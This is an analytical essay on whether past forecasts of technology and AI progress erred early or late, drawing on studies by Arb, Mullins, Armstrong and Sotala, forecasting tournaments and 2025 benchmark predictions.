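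In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having predicted it correctly. The subjects were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb left out their fiction and collected about a third of their non-fiction, then extracted every prediction it could find and worked with contractors to score them.

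Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The published percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column of this table counts as wrong.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, as published | Share correct if ambiguous cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
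| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls this record "fine", mainly because many of the correct predictions were not obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Asimov wrongly expected much ground traffic to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, but many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, and some of the easier ones were almost certain to come true, such as the prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would have conquered the common cold and that they would still be looking for a cure.

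Others think the record of futurists is bad, and much of the disagreement comes from how people score it. Published scores for one list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil range from 7% to 86%, and the higher score includes predictions that were off by a year or two. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were "at least partly" right, which could include many that a stricter judge would reject.

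Even scorers who use the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract the predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and score them on Arb's three-point scale. Ten of these predictions matched ones that Arb had scored, and the model gave seven of them the same mark. Its marks were generally harsher than Arb's. One article is a small test, but a disagreement over three predictions in ten could easily move a writer from "fine" to "bad".

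Difficulty matters even more than strictness, because a forecaster can get nearly everything right by predicting only what everyone already expects. Arb therefore rated each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. These ratings are guesses about what people believed decades ago, and Karnofsky concedes that no clear benchmark separates a good score from a bad one. Muehlhauser raises the same problem about long-range forecasts in general. Hardly anyone polled ordinary educated people at the time, so we can't tell whether the futurists did better than those people would have.

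Settling the dispute would not show whether the writers expected things too early or too late, because most of their predictions had no date. For undated predictions, Arb generally filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Those estimates are good enough to sort predictions into short-range and long-range, but not to measure timing errors. Of the predictions Arb marked right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, purely technological and dated, and the writers got 11 of those right.

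Karnofsky's summary of two other assessments of Kurzweil gives a better hint of whether predicted developments came late or early. Kurzweil made those predictions in 1999 and gave them target years. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% were flatly false. Karnofsky, who is sympathetic to Kurzweil, calls the predictions "too aggressive overall".

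### The studies that measured timing

The best-known evidence against a general bias comes from work for the US Department of Defense by the consultancy Tauri Group (later Bryce). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared technology forecasts with the dates on which the events happened. They found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though the reason is unclear from the data.

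The project behind that paper verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A 2012 extension raised the number to 1,055. Open Philanthropy then paid the same team to study forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and to include subjects other than technology.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) draws on 16 documents published between the 1960s and 2000, including Kahn and Wiener's book, a 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts, two NASA outlooks and *The Limits to Growth*. Carie Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts and judged 761 of them precise enough to assess. The forecasts covered technology, the economy, demographics, energy, the environment and natural resources.

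For each forecast, the researchers tried to establish whether the event had happened and, if so, when. They managed this for 435 forecasts, then dropped 12 with timing errors of more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistical analysis. A forecast counted as a success if the gap between the predicted and actual dates was no more than 30% of the time from the forecast to the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside that range.

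By this test, 152 of the 423 forecasts succeeded, or 36%. The rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy, the lowest of the six domains. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. That conclusion is too strong, because Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing and treated a lack of evidence that it was worse as proof that it was better. Forecasts from experts succeeded only 17% of the time, below the rate for guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was also unconvinced by its model of random guessing.

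On direction, Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the date of an event. The evidence includes a scatter plot in which the signed timing errors lie about evenly above and below zero. But a signed timing error requires a date on which the event happened, and Mullins states that the analysis leaves out every forecast without one. The published counts show how many forecasts this removes:

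| Outcome | Forecasts | Included in the finding on direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Event came within the allowed time | 152 | Yes |
| Event came, but too early or too late to succeed | 84 | Yes |
| No date on which the event happened | 187 | No |
| Total | 423 | |

So the finding on whether forecasts came true early or late covers 236 forecasts and omits the other 44% of the sample. Since Fye and colleagues also had to compare dates, their similar finding can't include forecasts of events that never happened.

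Among the 236 events that did happen, forecasters showed no overall tendency to expect things too soon. When Mullins's averages are weighted by the number of forecasts, events came an average of 1.0 years earlier than forecast. The median error was zero for forecasts based on models, scenarios or qualitative trends. For forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends, events came a median of 1.75 years later than forecast.

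Average timing errors can mislead because they leave out predicted events that have not happened. Only 19 of the experts' 58 forecasts had come true, and those events came an average of 6.3 years earlier than predicted. A reader who saw only that average would move the experts' forecasts to earlier dates, even though two-thirds of the events they expected had not happened. Nearly all of these forecasts came from RAND's 1964 survey, whose respondents predicted many things that had not happened half a century later.

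### Putting the missing forecasts back

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten forecasters each say an event will happen in 10 years, and someone checks the forecasts after 20 years. Five of the events happened, in years 7, 8, 10, 12 and 13. The other five have not happened yet.

The five known errors are −3, −2, 0, +2 and +3 years, which average zero, so the forecasters would appear unbiased in a study that used only these. The other five events are already at least ten years late. The median wait for all ten events is the midpoint between the fifth-shortest and sixth-shortest waits. The fifth event came in year 13, and the sixth will come after year 20, so the median wait is more than 16.5 years.

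| | Five events that happened | All ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Mean timing error (years) | 0 | more than +5 |
| Median timing error (years) | 0 | more than +6.5 |
| Correction factor | 0.97 | more than 1.39 |

The figures for all ten events are minimums, because they treat each event that had not yet happened as if it happened when the checking stopped. If some of the events never happen, their waits are infinite and no correction factor can describe the whole group. A forecaster would then need to estimate both the chance that an event ever happens and its timing if it does.

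Recent AI forecasts have the same problem, because the events with known dates are disproportionately those that came early. Waiting longer helps by adding the late events to the record, but events that never happen will still have no dates.

If all 187 missing forecasts count as late, Mullins's sample changes from one that looks balanced to one in which most forecasts expected events too soon. Only 25 of the dated events would also have to be late to make late forecasts a majority of the 423. The numerical trend forecasts alone supply that many, because half of their 52 dated events came at least 1.75 years after the predicted date.

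But this assumption is too harsh, because many of the 423 forecasts were about populations, incomes or crops, and a wrong forecast of that kind isn't necessarily late. If a forecaster said that something would continue until 2000 and it didn't, Mullins's team recorded a failure and did not look for a date. Mullins reports separate success rates for technology but not the number of technology forecasts with dates, so we can't tell from the published results how much the missing cases would change the results for technology forecasts alone.

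Mullins dropped 12 forecasts as outliers. In nine of them the event came far earlier than predicted, and in three it came far later. Restoring all 12 would shift the mean error further toward events arriving early, from −1.0 to −1.8 years. But in five of the nine early cases, the event had supposedly happened before the forecast. Mullins mentions a 1964 forecast that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant, so such cases are poor evidence that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress.

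The study's timing also made early outliers easier to find than late ones. Many of the forecasts were for 2000, and Mullins finished the study in 2018, so an event due in 2000 could be at most 18 years late, which is below the 23-year threshold for an outlier. An event that had not happened by 2018 was not an outlier either, because it had no date. The three late outliers all concern events due by 1990.

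The balance between early and late arrivals also depends partly on how forecasters worded their predictions. Under Mullins's rules, "by 2000" counts as a forecast for the year 2000, so an invention that appeared in 1990 is scored as ten years early even though the forecaster was right. "Within the next 20 years" counts as a range and is measured from its midpoint, so an invention that appears in year 15 is scored as five years late, even though that forecaster was also right.

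Some forecasts can be early or late depending on how their words are interpreted. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast may have been on time or even too slow if thousands of users count as wide access, but it was much too early if wide access takes billions. In a similar pair that Mullins gives, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be commonplace by then did not.

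### Who makes dated forecasts?

The old forecasts that researchers can check are not a fair sample of what people believed. People who think a technology is impossible, or who have no idea when it will arrive, have less reason to publish a date than enthusiasts do. New Space Economy points out that companies may describe a product as close to market to attract customers or capital, and that researchers may use strong language to draw attention to their field.

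Mullins's team checked its data for negative forecasts, which predict that something will not happen before a certain time, and found none. An example would be a sceptic's forecast in 1965 that nobody would land on the Moon before 1980, which would have been wrong because the landing came sooner. Without such forecasts, the data can't show how often the sceptics of the time were wrong.

The sample also excludes the 43% of assessable forecasts that Mullins's team did not verify, for lack of time or information. An invention that people use usually leaves more evidence than one that never appeared, so the verified forecasts probably came true more often than the rest. If so, the sample makes the record look better than it was and understates the overprediction.

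People remember some wrong forecasts better than others. They retell the ones about flying cars and underwater cities because those are funny, while a forecast that a technology would take 30 years, when it took 15, makes a duller story. This is a reason to distrust the popular belief that past forecasts were too optimistic, but not the studies that checked every usable forecast in a document, as Mullins's team tried to do.

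After reading many old predictions and histories of invention, Muehlhauser argued in an earlier blog post, *Futurism's Track Record*, that the "elite common sense" of a period had almost always greatly underestimated what would become technologically feasible. Muehlhauser thought futurists had judged feasibility far better, as long as they respected known physics, but had often expected things too soon. This contrast may explain how both reputations arose. Muehlhauser also thought, in agreement with Wise, that futurists had shown little ability to predict a technology's social effects, and added that they had been just as poor at predicting which working inventions would become popular products.

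Muehlhauser offered these as impressions and asked for a systematic survey to test them. No study covered here compares the two groups directly. Researchers have scored futurists because futurists wrote lists of predictions, whereas elite opinion mostly survives in scattered dismissals. One reader of the post, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, replied that most technology predictions are wrong and that too much optimism is more common than too much caution. The reader added that predictions from around 1900 had done much better than those from 1950 to 1970. If that is right, accuracy varies across the long technology record, and a forecaster who draws mainly on the post-war decades will find it lower.

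Another reader thought the most embarrassing failures were things that futurists had not predicted at all, such as home computers, the web and antibiotics. Someone replied that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" had described networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another reply was that so much science fiction has been published that some story will resemble almost any invention. An invention that nobody forecast has no forecast date and therefore no timing error, so studies that begin with a list of forecasts will always miss it.

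These gaps matter more for describing past opinion than for correcting new forecasts. Because the record leaves out sceptics, it makes educated people of 1960 look more optimistic than they were. But a forecaster who publishes a date for a new technology resembles the people who published dates before, and can learn from their errors even if they were unusually hopeful. The comparison is weaker for a survey such as AI Impacts', which asks every respondent for dates and so includes people who would never have volunteered one.

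### How far does the record support a later date?

The evidence suggests that people who expected a technology by a particular date tended to overpredict. In the clearest example, Kahn and Wiener considered nearly all the innovations on their list very likely by 2000, but fewer than half arrived. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 erred in the same direction. The studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins don't contradict this, because they measured timing only for events that happened.

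Predicted events that happened were about as likely to come early as late. The old forecasts were too optimistic mostly about events that had not happened by the time anyone checked, and the published results don't separate those that were slow from those that will never happen. A correction factor based only on Mullins's dated events would hardly change a new forecast. A forecaster who also counts the events that hadn't happened should move the forecast later, mainly by giving more probability to a very long wait or to the event never happening. The evidence doesn't provide a reliable multiplier for this adjustment.

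The case for moving forecasts later is weakest in computing. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications came true, which is much closer to the confidence they expressed than the rate for their whole list. If they meant a 90–95% chance, these forecasts were still slightly too optimistic, but adjusting them by the whole list's error would have overcorrected badly.

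## Where do AI forecasts made before deep learning belong?

All forecasts about AI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, form a reference class larger than the deep-learning record and smaller than the longer record of technology forecasting. They are about the same subject as the deep-learning record, but their reputation is closer to that of old technology forecasts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives the usual view, that overconfident predictions about AI are as old as the field.

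### The early optimists

That reputation comes largely from forecasts by a few famous people. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives a log error of +1.39. Contestants' 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark missed by about as much in the opposite direction.

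In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing better machines in 1978, leading to an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which would mean by the late 1990s.

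In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read many such predictions in their original sources. Several founders did expect human-level AI within a few decades, but later writers have often exaggerated the optimism of the period. In his best-known remark, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. The web list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes the remark without that context and counts it as a failed forecast of human-level AI.

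The most extreme quotation may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser also distrusts the article because its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he and his colleague John McCarthy had agreed at the time that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying this before 1977, so Minsky may have come to this view later.

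Other scientists were cautious from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "Will I live so long?" Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser thinks most early researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky.

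Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Investors became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but mainly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. Researchers have collected only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. By 1984, senior researchers were publicly warning one another against inflated expectations, and they coined the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse that might follow.

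### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

The best evidence about ordinary opinion in the field is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the next year. Respondents were asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level".

| Expected wait | Share of answers | Implied date | Result so far |
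|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 | Overprediction |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 | Overprediction |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 | Correct, if such a system ever exists |

Grace (2015) found in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of these answers had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year mark has since passed, and that share has fallen to 42%. The remaining answers gave no end date, so no later event can show that they were too early.

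A majority therefore overpredicted, but the typical answer was not far off. Grace puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. If the middle group's answers are spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median is about 42 years, or 2014. If human-level AI had arrived at the end of 2026, the correction factor would be 1.1 with Grace's median and 1.3 with the other. If it arrives in 2047, the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the factor will be between 1.5 and 1.8. All of these are far below the factor of 4 from Simon's chess forecast.

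The poll has serious weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives little detail about the method and leaves it unclear who ran the poll. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have picked 50. Even so, the poll has several times as many respondents as there are other known predictions from before 1980, as Grace points out, so if it disagrees with the famous optimists, the optimists are the outliers.

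Other experts of the time also sounded cautious. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI specialists when particular products would appear, and described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, made the first large study of these forecasts. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He left dates for partial or superhuman AI unchanged.

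The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, a popular theory at the time. They found some support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had placed AI about as far ahead as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive.

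The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each prediction was justified, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Several people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups:

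| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' forecasts no longer look alike. People who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest.

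Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there were still good reasons to doubt expert timelines, including the wide disagreement among them and the number of failed forecasts. The disagreement shows that many of the forecasts must be wrong, but not whether they are too early or too late. Armstrong and Sotala recommended wider uncertainty rather than later dates.

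The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and a forecast of it could fail only by naming a date that had already passed. Forecasts that were too late could not yet be shown to be wrong. Recent forecasts of AI milestones have the reverse problem, so part of the contrast between old overprediction and new underprediction comes from which forecasts could be scored.

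The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: five early forecasts from the field's founders, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that drawing on groups selected for optimism moves the median forecast about two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered statements instead of surveys moves it by less than a decade. It rates the forecasts as less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

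### How the start date changes the correction

When Muehlhauser wrote in 2016, people were asking whether AI's history of hype meant that current projections were also too optimistic. He drew no strong conclusion from the pattern of past forecasts, but the correction being discussed would have moved the dates later. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* still used that history as a warning in April 2021. Four months later, Steinhardt's contestants made the MATH forecast that turned out to be far too low. People who raise past errors today usually do so to argue for earlier dates.

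The class still covers AI, but it now starts in 2012 instead of 1956. Correcting a ten-year forecast by Simon's chess error would make it forty years, while correcting it by the MATH error would make it two years and four months. Nobody should use a single famous miss as a correction factor, but people often remember each period by such misses.

The start date also matters to forecasters who ignore old predictions and count years without success. A model from Open Philanthropy treats each year of serious AI research as a trial that could have produced artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI, explaining the model, counts 65 failed trials from 1956 to 2021. Counting from 2012 gives only nine. In a simple version of the model, the chance of success within the next *k* years, after *n* failures, is

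*k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1/*p* − 1),

where *p* is the chance of success that the forecaster gave to the first trial. Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating chances from few cases, sets *p* at 50%. The chance of success in the ten years after 2021 is then 13% with a 1956 start and 50% with a 2012 start. Open Philanthropy considers 50% far too high for a first trial. If *p* is 1%, the two answers are 6% and 8%, so the start date matters much less to someone who thought from the beginning that the problem was hard.

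Changing the start date of a forecast collection changes more than the period. The famous early forecasts were mostly volunteered guesses about human-level AI, whereas most scored forecasts since 2012 are answers to surveys or contests about narrower milestones. A fairer comparison would use surveys about human-level AI from both periods. AI Impacts lists these for the years just before deep learning became dominant:

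| Survey | Respondents | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | 2085 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | not given | after 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | 2030–2050 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | 2035 |

None of these dates has arrived yet. If human-level AI arrives before 2030, all six medians will have been too late, although the forecasts all predate the deep-learning record or fall at its start. AI Impacts thinks several of the groups contained too many optimists, so typical researchers may have expected even later dates. The AI@50 audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Most of the people polled at AI@50, half a century after that workshop, expected human-level AI to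 take at least another fifty years.

### Is 2012 a real boundary?

A forecaster can make a record look one-sided by choosing where it begins, so the best defence of starting in 2012 is evidence unrelated to forecasting errors. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computation was used to train 123 notable AI systems since 1952. Until about 2010, the amount doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with general improvements in computer chips. After that, it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies computation by about 64 and the later rate by about a million.

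Growth became much faster and stayed that way, but Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump at the start, and the doubling time is almost the same whether the new era starts in 2010 or 2012. They also suggest a break in late 2015, when companies began training models with 10 to 100 times more computation than the existing trend, though they are less confident about it.

People had noticed the change before the big underpredictions occurred. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez published an analysis of training computation from 2012 onward, and an addendum the next year found much slower growth before 2012. Both appeared more than a year before Steinhardt's contest, so nobody invented the boundary to explain the contest's results.

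However, a change in how researchers build AI does not necessarily change how well people forecast it. The researchers surveyed in 2016 already knew about deep learning, and when Alexander scored their forecasts in 2023, as many milestones had arrived early as late. Someone who chose a start date only to make the errors one-sided would pick a year closer to 2020. Overprediction also continued after 2012. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites failed predictions about self-driving cars from both 1958 and 2016.

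The early 1970s look like a more important turning point for forecasters' attitudes. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, most researchers had begun by then to see how hard human-level AI would be, and they were careful not to make bold claims for decades afterwards. If that caution lasted into the deep-learning era, it could help explain why researchers were slow to expect rapid progress.

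The exact year makes little difference, because few of the scored forecasts date from between 2010 and 2016. Whether to include the optimists of 1956 to 1973 matters more, and should depend on the kind of forecast being corrected. They volunteered dates for a machine nobody knew how to build. Their forecasts resemble Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations for 2000, and are a reasonable warning about a modern enthusiast's announcement. The 1972 poll is a closer match for a survey of AI researchers, and it supports a much smaller shift towards later dates.

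## Do the same forecasters err in different directions on different subjects?

The founders of AI who expected thinking machines by the 1990s and the researchers who underestimated language models in 2022 answered different questions in different decades. Comparing their errors can't show whether the direction of error depends on the forecaster, the subject or the period. A better test is to compare forecasts that one group made on several subjects at the same time. A single correction might work for all of the group's forecasts only if they err in the same direction on every subject.

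### Superforecasters on AI and climate technology

The main test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded other participants. The 172 questions had horizons from a few years to the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of them had known answers, and the institute published the scores that September.

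Four of the 38 concerned AI performance. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts), and the fourth was about the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
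| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving the actual score a low probability doesn't prove bias, because a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible scores. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that all three benchmark scores were well above what participants had expected, and the gold medal came sooner than they had predicted. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by a larger margin.

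The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. The hydrogen forecasts were wrong by a factor of about two, and the carbon capture forecasts by factors of 32 and 60.

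On all six questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who looked only at the AI questions would conclude that superforecasters are too cautious about new technology, while someone who looked only at the hydrogen and carbon capture questions would conclude the opposite.

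The superforecasters provide a cleaner comparison than the experts. The institute scored experts on questions within their own field, so the AI experts and the climate experts were largely different people, and their errors could differ in direction because the two professions have different habits. That can't explain the same change among superforecasters, whose record comes from forecasting many subjects.

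### Would a simple rule have done better?

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule, although they easily beat a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

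This result is less bad for the forecasters than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts nothing unusual does well on both. The comparison also pools all the subjects, so a rule could score well overall because of the questions on nuclear weapons and still do badly on those about AI.

Even so, the rules suggest a simple check on a forecast's direction. A forecaster who expects a quantity to depart from its trend should have a reason specific to that quantity. A general belief that technology disappoints would have improved the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts but worsened the four about AI, and the belief that it always exceeds expectations would have had the opposite effect.

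### Four kinds of forecast about AI

The climate comparison changes the technology and the thing being measured at the same time. A tournament on Metaculus kept to AI and varied the measure. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned the questions in 2019, analysed the 69 out of 111 that had clear answers by June 2023. They fell into four categories:

- scores on AI benchmarks
- computing power, such as the performance of the best graphics chips per dollar
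- the number of new papers in particular areas of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies

In his analysis, Javier Prieto calculated where each question's actual value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. A result at the 80th percentile, for example, meant that the crowd had given an 80% chance to a lower value. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where lower is better, so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. If a crowd has no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

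Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, by an amount that chance could easily produce. Because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, the results for all 69 questions together were consistent with an even spread, and the crowd looked unbiased.

Overestimates also tended to be large. When a result was below the crowd's median, it was more likely to fall under the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median should fall under the 10th percentile.

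Prieto found no clear relation between accuracy and the time from a question's closing to its answer, although the comparison is only between waits of under a year and waits of about two years. Longer waits in some categories therefore probably don't explain the differences between them. But Prieto doubts that every category measures AI progress. Several questions about computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mostly on when conference deadlines fall.

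In replies to readers of Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Prieto traced the biggest misses on computing power to a jump in the price of graphics chips. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up, and both were temporary. Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd really had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but expected that forecasters had already learned from the mistake.

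### Forecasts for 2025

There is some evidence that they had. In December 2024 and January 2025, the AI Digest project collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it found mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This is a far more enthusiastic group than the superforecasters of 2022. Epoch AI gives the medians and the results:

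| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
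| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Results on RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost exactly matched the forecasts. Progress on Cybench and OSWorld was faster than expected, while SWE-bench Verified fell seven points short of the forecast. Forecasters slightly underpredicted progress on the benchmarks as a whole, though some of the most bullish overshot. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), reports that among the project's staff, Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench relative to other forecasters, by expecting too much progress.

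Some of the accuracy came from timing. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, with scores of 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that announcement, so they had already seen the year's first big jump when they made their predictions.

The respondents' reasons help explain the errors. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend and argued only that the test was hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, people argued that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped where it did.

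Revenue was the largest underprediction. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents predicted $16 billion, or 3.4 times the survey's figure. If they reached that forecast by multiplying the starting figure, the same multiple would have given $21.8 billion from the correct one, and the outdated baseline explains nearly half of the miss, measured as a ratio. The rest of the miss is because they underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year rather than 3.4-fold.

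We can also express this as a waiting time. If revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed $16 billion after about seven months instead of twelve, a log error of roughly −0.5. Public concern had not reached the forecast level by the end of the year. The respondents had expected it to grow four- or fivefold, but it grew by about 50%.

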